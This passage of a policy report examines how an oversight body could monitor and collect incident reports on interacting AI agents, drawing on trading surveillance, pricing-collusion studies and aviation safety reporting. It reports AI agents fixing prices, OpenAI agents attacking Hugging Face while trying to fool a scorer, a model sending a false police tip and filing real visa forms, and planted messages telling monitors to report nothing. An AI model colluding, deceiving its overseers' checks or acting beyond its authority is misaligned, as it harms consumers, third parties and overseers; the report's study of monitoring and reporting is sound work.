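In 2024 FINRA processed an average of 716 billion market events a day, more than twice as many as in 2020, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. It sent 1,369 referrals about suspected market abuse to other authorities that year. With about 252 trading days in a year, that is roughly one referral for every 130 billion events, although the referral count omits FINRA's cases against its own members. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) allocates $808 million to the department responsible for surveillance, inspections of firms and enforcement. An AI oversight body would have far fewer events to process at first, but it should expect to spend most of its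 money following up on alerts.

### A scheme split between brokers

Layering shows why FINRA needs data from more than one firm. In layering, a manipulator places orders he means to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Suppose a share trades at about $10.00. Through broker A, he offers small lots for sale at falling prices. Other traders think sellers are rushing to get out, and they lower their prices. Through broker B, he buys 3,000 shares at $9.95 and then cancels the remaining offers at broker A. He then reverses the trick, using small buy orders to push the price up, and sells the 3,000 shares at $10.10. He makes $450 within a few minutes.

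A customer may often cancel orders at Broker A while buying low and selling high at Broker B. Only someone with both sets of records can see that the orders at A repeatedly move the price just before the trades at B.

SEC's *Complaint* (2016) alleged that two traders, Joseph Taub and Elazar Shmalo, did something similar on a large scale, using 36 accounts at nine brokers, some in the names of relatives. They allegedly pushed a share's price up or down with small orders from "helper" accounts and made the profitable trades in "winner" accounts, almost always at a different clearing firm. The SEC counted at least 23,000 such episodes in two years and more than $26 million in profits. In December 2020 a court entered a final judgment against Taub, with his consent.

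Each broker could close an account but could not see the wider scheme it was part of. Several questioned the pattern of orders, and one warned Shmalo that it would close his account if he did it again. The traders apologised and carried on, or opened accounts elsewhere. In September 2014, one broker closed at least six of Taub's accounts, which had made about $9.9 million. Four months later, Shmalo opened an account at the same broker and made another $328,000 before it closed that one too.

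Such arrangements were common. According to Gira, 47% of FINRA's cross-market alerts about shares in 2016 involved two or more participants who seemed to be acting together. In April of that year, FINRA began sending brokers monthly reports of suspicious orders passing through them. If the orders are part of a pattern involving a second firm, the report replaces that firm's name with a random number that stays the same from month to month, according to FINRA's *Potential Manipulation Report*. A broker can therefore see when its customer repeatedly appears with the same unnamed firm.

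By November layering had fallen by 75%, Gira said. There was no comparison group, and some manipulators may have switched to methods that the reports did not cover. Still, the idea would suit AI agents well. An oversight body could tell the café chain that its buying agent had placed nine matching orders with company 48213, and send the wholesaler the corresponding notice, long before the body had enough evidence to open an investigation. Neither company would learn anything new about the other's business.

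### What to watch among AI agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends logging changes to agents' stored memory as well as their messages and actions. Four kinds of signal seem most useful, though each can have an innocent cause.

| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors' prices rise together | Their agents have learned not to undercut one another | Costs have risen for everyone | Did sellers without competitors raise prices too? |
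| Message traffic jumps, or the same text appears in many places | Instructions are spreading from agent to agent | A seasonal rush or a popular template | Who sent the text first, and did recipients act on it? |
| Agents use far more of a shared resource | They are stuck in a loop, racing one another or working on something else | A product launch | Does the use match the tasks people assigned? |
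| Agents at unconnected firms change behaviour at the same time | They share a faulty model or have read the same planted message | Public news | Which model and data sources do they share? |

A signal such as an outage is useful only if someone asks what caused it. After the outage that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI repaired its system and resumed the test.

A monitor can use rules to detect known patterns, as in trading. The café chain's loop would trigger a rule that flags repeated orders for the same goods between the same two agents at rising prices, with no delivery in between. In a counterpart to layering, one agent would reserve most of a hotel's rooms to make them look scarce, a second would sell rooms it already holds, and the first would then cancel. In procurement, a monitor could look for bidding agents that take turns winning. To detect planted instructions, it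 could look for agents that receive the same text and then contact the same unfamiliar address.

These rules need a baseline of ordinary behaviour, which nobody has for many uses of agents. Traders know roughly how often honest customers cancel orders, but no one yet knows how often an honest purchasing agent does. Idowu and colleagues also warn that similar training can make agents behave alike even when they are not coordinating. A monitor would have to spend its first months mostly measuring ordinary behaviour, separately for each kind of market.

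### Evidence that pricing software can collude

Economists have studied coordinated prices more closely than any of the other signals. In a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues, simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in the same market and ended up charging more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival retaliated by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. A monitor can look for this pattern.

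The main evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations that Assad, Clark and colleagues first released in 2020. German law requires stations to report each price change almost immediately, so the researchers had detailed records for the whole country. They did not know which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

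Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they have better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the adoption rate across each station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. A head office's decision to buy software for the brand should have little to do with conditions at any one station.

Margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but those with no competitor nearby gained nothing. If the gains had come only from better demand forecasting or less waste, those stations should have benefited too. The clearest result came from areas with exactly two stations, where margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. The 2024 journal version found the same pattern in areas with three stations.

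The study's weakness is that the researchers had to guess who used the software and could not examine how it worked. A register of which firms use which pricing agents would remove the guesswork. The study still shows that outsiders can detect probable collusion from prices alone if they have price records from before the software arrived and some sellers without competitors for comparison.

Language models can reach high prices without long practice in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents in a simulated market with two sellers soon charged more than competitive prices. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions altered how much more they charged, so a firm could make its agent more collusive by accident. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025)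 found that simulated sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and that some models colluded more than others.

In a February 2026 test by the evaluation company Andon Labs, several models each ran a simulated vending machine at the same site and could email one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three competitors to join an open price-fixing cartel. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the test shows what an agent may do under that kind of pressure but provides little evidence of how often ordinary deployed agents would do the same.

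Behaviour other than pricing can spread in a similar way. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds, yet whole populations settled on one name. A small group that kept using another name could then switch everyone else to it. A monitor would need records of the whole population to notice that a few agents were steering the rest, because each pair viewed separately would show only successful cooperation.

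All the language-model experiments took place in simplified settings. They show that current kinds of agents can coordinate, while the evidence from petrol stations suggests that even simpler software may already do so in a real market.

### Measures borrowed from cartel enforcement

Idowu and colleagues adapt five types of human anti-collusion measures to AI agents: detection, sanctions, rewards for confession, market design and governance. Their paper is conceptual, and most of its proposals still need testing.

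The sanctions include lower scores during training, loss of tools and exclusion from a marketplace. In one simulation, a penalty for pricing above the market average nearly eliminated collusion once it was large enough. Outside a simulation, however, a company can slightly modify a banned agent and return it under a new name, much as Taub and Shmalo returned with new accounts. Penalties would therefore work better against the responsible company than against the agent, but penalizing the company again requires reliable identifiers.

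Rewards for confession have worked well against human cartels. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for agents, in which the first to report collusion keeps its profits and avoids punishment. But an agent that has only learned that high prices are profitable may not recognise that it has anything to confess, and other agents might file false reports to harm competitors.

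Offering the reward to companies seems more promising because it would give them a reason to investigate a suspiciously profitable pricing agent. If only the first company to report were immune from penalties, each would have to consider whether its competitor was looking at the same figures and might report first.

Market design can make collusion harder. Sealed bids stop agents from reacting to one another's offers, and a marketplace can delay or combine the price information it publishes. It can also encourage variety among agents. A 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues, cited by Idowu and colleagues, found less collusion when there were more agents and their algorithms differed. Germany's public record of petrol prices helps drivers and made it possible to study collusion, but it also gives pricing software a fast, complete view of rivals' prices. A marketplace could instead send detailed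 prices to the oversight body immediately and publish them later.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Harmful interactions are likely to be rare, so even an accurate monitor will probably produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents interact 10 million times a day and 10 of those interactions are harmful. A monitor that flags 99% of harmful interactions and 0.1% of harmless ones will catch nearly all of the 10, but it will also raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alert in 1,000 will be real.

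Reviewing every alert at 10 minutes each would take more than 200 analysts working eight hours a day. They would find nothing wrong in 999 of every 1,000 cases, and after a few weeks many would probably start closing alerts in bulk.

The usual remedy is to screen in stages, with cheap checks first and expensive ones later. Suppose a second screen compares both firms' records for each flagged interaction, keeps 95% of the harmful ones and lets through 2% of the false alarms. A third reads the messages, keeps 95% of what is harmful and lets through 10% of the remaining false alarms. These rates are illustrative, but the effect is large:

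| After this stage | Harmful interactions still flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen: simple rules | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Second screen: both firms' records | 9.4 | 200 | 1 in 22 |
| Third screen: text of messages | 8.9 | 20 | 1 in 3 |

Analysts now receive about 29 cases a day, so a team of seven or eight can spend two hours on each. Staging also protects privacy, because the monitor reads the messages of about 200 exchanges instead of 10 million.

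The three screens together, however, miss about 400 harmful interactions a year, compared with about 40 for the first screen alone. The body should therefore have analysts review a small random sample of rejected alerts and of interactions that no screen flagged. Random checks also make it harder for agents to learn which behaviour goes unnoticed.

The table's figures assume that the screens' errors are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of the first screen's false alarms come from an error that the second screen also makes, such as treating every bulk discount as a sign of collusion. The second screen would pass all 1,000 of those alerts, along with 2% of the other 9,000, for a total of 1,180 false alarms instead of 200. A new stage therefore helps most when it uses different information from the earlier ones.

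Counting single interactions also works better for some harms than for others. A planted instruction may be harmful by itself, but none of the café chain's nine orders was. The software should group related orders into episodes and score each episode, so that it has fewer items to score and more evidence about each one.

### AI systems as monitors

If agents became widespread, no team of people could read the messages in the third screen quickly enough, so AI systems will probably have to do much of the monitoring. The most detailed official proposal for this is in *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which examines how AI could change retail finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, commissioned the review from Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Mills recommends that the FCA consider an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI tools would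 follow outcomes across firms in near real time. The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to adopt it.

Mills is particularly concerned about changes in widely used models. Suppose 200 lenders rely on the same model, and each receives 1,000 applications a month. An update causes the model to wrongly refuse 23 applicants in 1,000 instead of 20. A lender would expect its monthly figure to vary by four or five anyway, so three more refusals would not stand out. Across all the lenders, wrongful refusals would rise from 4,000 to 4,600. Chance would typically move that total by only about 60, so a supervisor with the combined figures would see at once that something had changed.

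Under the proposal, AI tools could triage firms' reports, connect evidence and draft requests for information. They could recommend actions or prepare them for approval, but human supervisors would make the decisions. The FCA would need much more structured data from firms than it receives now, and Mills suggests a phased introduction because small firms would need more time. He also advises the FCA to decide in advance how serious a finding must be before it acts. Otherwise, better monitoring could lead supervisors to pursue trivial problems and discourage useful experiments.

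Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about speed, arguing that supervision after the event becomes ineffective when AI systems act autonomously and that regulators must become more active. Their argument is persuasive for loops and spreading instructions, which can cause damage overnight, but less so for slow price increases, where a monthly review of good data may be enough.

An AI monitor may share faults with the agents it watches. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber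 and colleagues, 2025) found that models grading other models' work favoured those similar to themselves.

If the wholesaler's agent interprets "40 units" as 40 sacks, a monitor built on the same model may well make the same mistake and classify the sale as ordinary. Buying the monitor from another developer would help only partly. A simple rule that compares the quantity with the chain's previous orders would be a better safeguard because it does not interpret language.

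The agents could also influence the monitor. A message might contain an instruction for any AI system that reads it to report nothing unusual. Idowu and colleagues suggest that agents and their monitors could collude, citing experiments in which language models hid messages inside ordinary text. A monitor that reads untrusted messages should therefore be unable to close cases permanently or change its own rules. It should also track outcomes such as prices and deliveries, which reveal some harms that the text does not.

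The oversight body can measure the monitor's detection rate by adding simulated incidents to a copy of its data. If it adds 100 order loops and the monitor finds 80, the 99% detection rate in the calculation above was much too high. Staff who did not build the monitor should design these tests, because its builders will tend to include only the kinds of incidents it can already detect.

### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

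Trading surveillance depends on standard messages. An order to buy 100 shares means the same thing at every broker, and a few fields describe it fully. AI agents, however, negotiate in ordinary language, call one another's software and sometimes invent abbreviations. Two records may use the same word for different things, as the café chain and its wholesaler did, so a monitor has to interpret messages before comparing them and will sometimes make mistakes.

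Markets also have few venues and known members. FINRA's reports to brokers need only 15 codes to identify where suspicious orders took place. FINRA oversaw 3,184 firms at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. It can demand records from all of them, but agents on the open internet have no comparable membership.

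The law is also less clear. Layering is an offence, so a FINRA analyst knows what an alert might prove. In the United States and the European Union, companies generally do not break competition law if they keep prices high by watching one another, without any agreement or contact. A monitor could therefore show that two pricing agents had learned to punish price cuts and still have no violation to refer. Legislators would have to decide whether companies should change their agents in such cases. Until they decide, the oversight body could publish its findings or ask the marketplace to change its design.

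These differences matter least in a large marketplace with its own order forms and registered sellers, which already resembles an exchange. An oversight body could start there by looking for a few well-understood patterns and having a person check every alert. Outside such marketplaces, the café chain's loop would probably still go unnoticed until a café manager questioned the nine coffee deliveries.

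## Running an incident reporting system

A café manager who questions nine coffee deliveries can complain to head office or to the wholesaler, but neither can tell her whether other firms' agents are stuck in the same loop. An oversight body could, if those firms reported to it. Outside marketplaces, the body has no stream of transactions to search, so reports would be its main source of information.

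Existing reporting laws have done little to bring incidents with AI agents to light. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached and government testers. California and the EU already had reporting laws by then. The details of such a law, starting with its definition of an incident, largely determine which incidents it catches.

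### What counts as an incident

A reporting duty can depend on what agents do or on the harm that follows. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents, which the administration calls "super intelligence". The document defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or safeguards their operator has set. Such an incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

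The EU AI Act starts from harm. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act never mentions near misses. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models does mention them, but as a reason for developers to reassess their own risks.

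The two approaches give different answers for the kinds of events an oversight body would care about:

| Event | Control incident? | Serious incident in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| The café chain's nine orders | No, because every agent kept within its limits | Probably not, because the loss is modest |
| Petrol prices that rise as stations' software interacts | No, for the same reason | Unlikely, because each driver loses little |
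| The attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Arguably, and OpenAI did notify the EU |
| A planted instruction that spreads between agents | No, because the agents were following an attacker's instruction | Only if serious harm follows |
| An unauthorised payment that fails by luck | Near miss | No |

The US definition allows for several agents, which suits a case like the attack on Hugging Face. But it requires at least one of them to overstep, and in many interaction incidents none does. It also treats an action that results from a malicious prompt as instructed. If a planted message passed through agents at 50 companies, none of the 50 would have a control incident to report on that ground alone. An executive of Mitiga, a security company, criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

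An oversight body could add interaction incidents to its own list of incident types. It should require firms to report events they can see, such as an unexpected loss or a breached limit in a dealing with another organisation's agent. A firm with only half the records cannot tell whether a single agent was at fault, so the body should not ask it to identify interaction incidents. The body can work out later which kind of event it was.

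### The EU's guidelines on Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. On 26 September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for this article, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidelines assume each incident is a single event caused by one system. It cites German petrol prices, the Flash Crash, and a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless to the model. It calls for the guidelines to mention interactions between AI systems and harm that builds up over many events.

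The Act's wording is broader than this criticism implies. It covers systems that "indirectly" lead to serious harm, so several providers could each have to report the same event. But a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and the wholesaler's provider might never establish either with only the wholesaler's log. The Commission could help by using its guidelines to tell providers to report a suspected interaction before they can explain it. The guidelines could not create new duties, because they only interpret the Act.

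Separate draft guidelines from May 2026 treat connected agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose as one system, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. This would help with part of the problem, such as a bank whose agents decide on loans together, but not with agents from unconnected companies, which have no common purpose or provider.

The European Commission expected the final guidelines on Article 73 of the AI Act to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. But the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Article 73 covers only those systems, so companies will probably not have to report under it before then.

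Under a separate duty in Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI also filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. Hennis doubts that the incident met the definition, since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. He suggests that OpenAI reported it anyway because it had just promised to disclose more. A company under less public scrutiny could have read the same definition and decided not to report.

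### Losses too small to report

Thresholds based on harm are especially weak when the harm is spread over many firms. Suppose a law requires a company to report any AI incident that costs it €500,000 or more. A faulty exchange between agents then cascades through ten delivery firms and costs each one €60,000. The total loss is €600,000, but each firm's loss is below the threshold, so none has to report the incident and the oversight body doesn't hear about it.

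Applying the threshold to the whole cascade would not help, because no firm knows about the other nine. Lowering the threshold to €50,000 would bring in all ten reports, but also one for every ordinary fault of that size. If a full report takes 40 hours of staff time, the ten firms would spend 400 hours on theirs, and companies with unrelated faults might together spend far more.

A short notice would take less work than a full report. Any firm that lost more than €10,000 in a dealing with another organisation's agent could send the body the time, the agents' identifiers, the shared reference and the amount lost, which might take 20 minutes. The body's software would group notices that had a reference or an agent in common and add up the losses. The body would ask for full reports only when a group's losses passed €500,000 or the group included at least five firms.

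The number of firms matters because some will never notice their loss. If only seven of the ten send notices, the recorded total is €420,000, and a test based on money alone would still miss the cascade.

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

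- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

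California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents did not meet the threshold for the state's main AI reporting duty, according to GovAI. The attack injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Of the incidents on the list, deception comes closest, since the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. But a developer has to report deception only if it also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the agents broke into only one company and took a limited amount of data.

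Supporters see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as trusting companies to manage their risks while letting the government check their claims. The paper concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Revising the reporting threshold seems a good place to start, because it excludes the best-documented incident of 2026.

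GovAI drew seven recommendations from the episode:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use of its models.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Make it easier to attribute actions to particular agents.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Test safe harbours, which are legal promises not to penalise people who report in good faith, to encourage early and candid reports.
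7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would most affect which incidents an oversight body learns about. But GovAI aims them mostly at developers of the leading models, so the ten delivery firms would still not have to report anything.

Mandatory reports of near misses could also overwhelm the body, because agents constantly try things that a safeguard blocks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would sensibly require developers to report a near miss only if it posed a serious risk to national security or public safety and something other than their own safeguards prevented it. An oversight body could apply the same safeguard test to smaller harms. If a spending limit stops a buying agent's $30,000 order, the firm can just log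 it, but the firm should report the order if it fails only because the wholesaler's server is down.

### Who should report

SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and Moran's bill all place the reporting duty on developers, but deployers often have better evidence of interaction incidents. The developer of the café chain's model may never see the orders, while the chain has the log, the invoices and the nine deliveries. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities, but only if the system is high-risk.

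Developers may also be unable to report on models that anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on these models and on agents. It cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. No developer has a log of a model running on someone else's computer, so the first report of such a worm would have to come from a victim.

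Victims and bystanders are often the first to notice an incident. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems while OpenAI still believed it had fixed the problem. Fernández Ashman and colleagues found no structured route in the EU's draft guidelines for reports from users, researchers or whistleblowers. SB 53 does better because it requires the Office of Emergency Services to also accept reports from the public, but the same narrow definition of an incident applies to those reports.

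Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. For multi-agent systems, a reasonable division would be to require reports from developers, marketplace operators and the larger deployers, and invite them from everyone else. Mandatory reports would give the body a more complete record of serious events. Voluntary ones could reveal a problem that the rules had not anticipated, or that a company preferred to keep quiet. (A later section deals with what people affected by an incident can demand after they complain.)

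An open reporting channel would attract false reports, some of them from agents. Staff should be able to call back the person who filed a report, and should look for the same event in another firm's records before acting on the report. The behavior of one of Anthropic's models has already shown why these checks are needed.

### Three dates for a false police tip

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic disclosed this in October, along with other unintended actions by models it was testing. One model that could not load a practice copy of a government form found the real form on a State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), it filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them.

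The Philadelphia case, though not caused by a group of agents, shows why a reporting deadline needs a carefully chosen starting point. TechRadar reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days, which puts its discovery around 28 September. Hoefer reports that Anthropic notified the police in early October.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model sends the tip | 18 July | 0 |
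| Anthropic detects it | About 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic notifies the police | Early October | At least 75 |

Most reporting laws count the time limit from when the company learns of an incident. Here, the company learned of the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it happened. If such laws had covered the tip, the report would have been due by 13 October under a 15-day limit, 5 October under a seven-day limit and 1 October under a 72-hour limit, which is still 75 days after the tip. Cutting the limit from 15 days to 72 hours would have brought the deadline forward by 12 days, while better monitoring could have brought it forward by up to 72.

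A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also favours companies that don't look carefully for incidents. A firm that checks its agents' outgoing messages every day must report an incident within days, while a firm that never checks may never have to report it. One answer is to run the deadline from when the company should have known about the incident, given the records it had. Lawyers would argue over the exact day, but a company could no longer gain by ignoring its own logs.

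Each report should also state when the incident occurred, when the company detected it and when it told those affected. The body could then publish typical delays for each company or type of agent. There have been other cases like Philadelphia. According to TechRadar's article, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model.

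The police received the tip on the first day and could in principle have reported it themselves, but they had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it. If the message had carried an agent identifier, they would have known whom to call.

### Deadlines in law

The main schemes differ more in what triggers a report than in how long they allow.

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
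|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | High-risk duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay; the code of practice allows 2 to 15 days for a first report | In force |
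| SB 53, California | Developers of the most capable models, to the Office of Emergency Services | One of four critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours after learning of the incident or having reason to believe it occurred | Begins in January 2027 |
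| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Department designates, to the department | Evasion of human control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities and some near misses | 7 days after knowing or reasonably believing it occurred; sooner for imminent harm | Bill in Congress |
| SAFE | Companies, to an industry exchange | None in law | None in law | Proposal |

Congress may return to incident reporting in January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large bipartisan majorities might support making it mandatory.

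Slides from a May 2026 NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, warn against reporting deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. An engineer who must explain a cascade within 72 hours may guess, and for an interaction incident the guess will probably rest on one firm's log. Compliance with a vague deadline can be hard to check. Hennis notes that the Commission has not revealed when OpenAI's report on the German wiki arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came "without undue delay".

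Reporting in stages avoids much of this conflict. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents in three steps. They send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

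The same steps would suit AI agents. Within 24 hours, the café chain could report that its agent had ordered coffee nine times from the wholesaler's agent, even if it didn't yet know why. That would be enough for the body to tell the wholesaler to keep its logs and to check whether other buyers had the same problem. Weeks later, the chain could explain the mismatch between "accepted" and "confirmed".

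A company should also warn the organisations its agents have affected before it completes its official report, as the voluntary US practices recommend. It should share timelines and transcripts with the response teams of affected parties, including third parties that were not the final target, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

### Why pilots report to NASA

Who receives the reports affects how much people are willing to say. The US practices call for companies to send voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA. NIST does not regulate AI companies, but the NSA is an intelligence agency, which may deter foreign firms. In the EU, developers report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the Commission can fine them. Aviation solved a similar problem 50 years ago by sending reports to an agency with no power over pilots.

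On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all use it, and it works in four steps:

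1. The reporter describes the event on a form and puts her name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts, who are mostly experienced pilots and controllers, read the report and may call her with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip to her with a date stamp, as proof that she reported, and keeps no copy of it.
4. The analysts remove names, companies and other identifying details, then add selected reports to a public database. If they spot an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

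The Aviation Safety Reporting System gives reporters limited protection. If the FAA later finds that a reporter broke a rule, it will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that she reported within ten days, acted inadvertently and has had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The system does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with names included.

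NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. These numbers do not measure how dangerous flying is, since they also depend on how willing crews are to report. If crews report 40 of 1,000 near misses one year, and 80 of 500 the next because they trust the system more, reports double even though near misses halve. The protection also distorts the sample, because a pilot has most reason to report a mistake that the FAA may already have noticed. NASA also does not verify most of what people report. The body could learn from reports that a hazard exists and how it arises, but it would need other data, such as logs, to find out how common the hazard is.

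An AI oversight body could copy much of this. The engineers on call at OpenAI who advised that testing could continue might have described their doubts to an agency that could not punish them or their employer. But a body with the power to halt agents would be a poor recipient for such reports, for the same reason the FAA was. It could pay a separate organisation to receive them, as the FAA pays NASA. Senator Markey's proposed board might be able to receive near-miss reports itself, because it could not make rules.

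Removing names from reports makes related reports harder to match, and this is a more serious problem for agents than for aircraft. The body can connect two firms' reports only if both contain the agents' identifiers or a shared reference, and these identify the firms. The analysts would have to match the reports before removing those details. NASA does this when several people report the same event, but its analysts usually need only a time and a place. Reports about agents may arrive weeks apart, so an AI body would have to keep the references longer, in a form that only a few staff could read.

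### Safe harbour and accountability

Companies need different protection than pilots do, because they fear lawsuits as well as regulators. A candid report may state what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that these details would help people prevent the next incident but could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

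SAFE, the proposed industry exchange, offers no legal protection, so a court might later order a company to hand over any description of its own failure that it had shared there. An earlier exchange dealt with this risk partly by limiting what companies share. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the agreement. Much of this information concerns attackers or models in general, so it is less embarrassing than an account of a company's own mistakes. The Future of Life Institute found few details of how companies use the agreement.

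Such an exchange can still spread technical warnings quickly, but it is less likely to produce candid accounts of negligence. It would also leave out the café chain and most other deployers.

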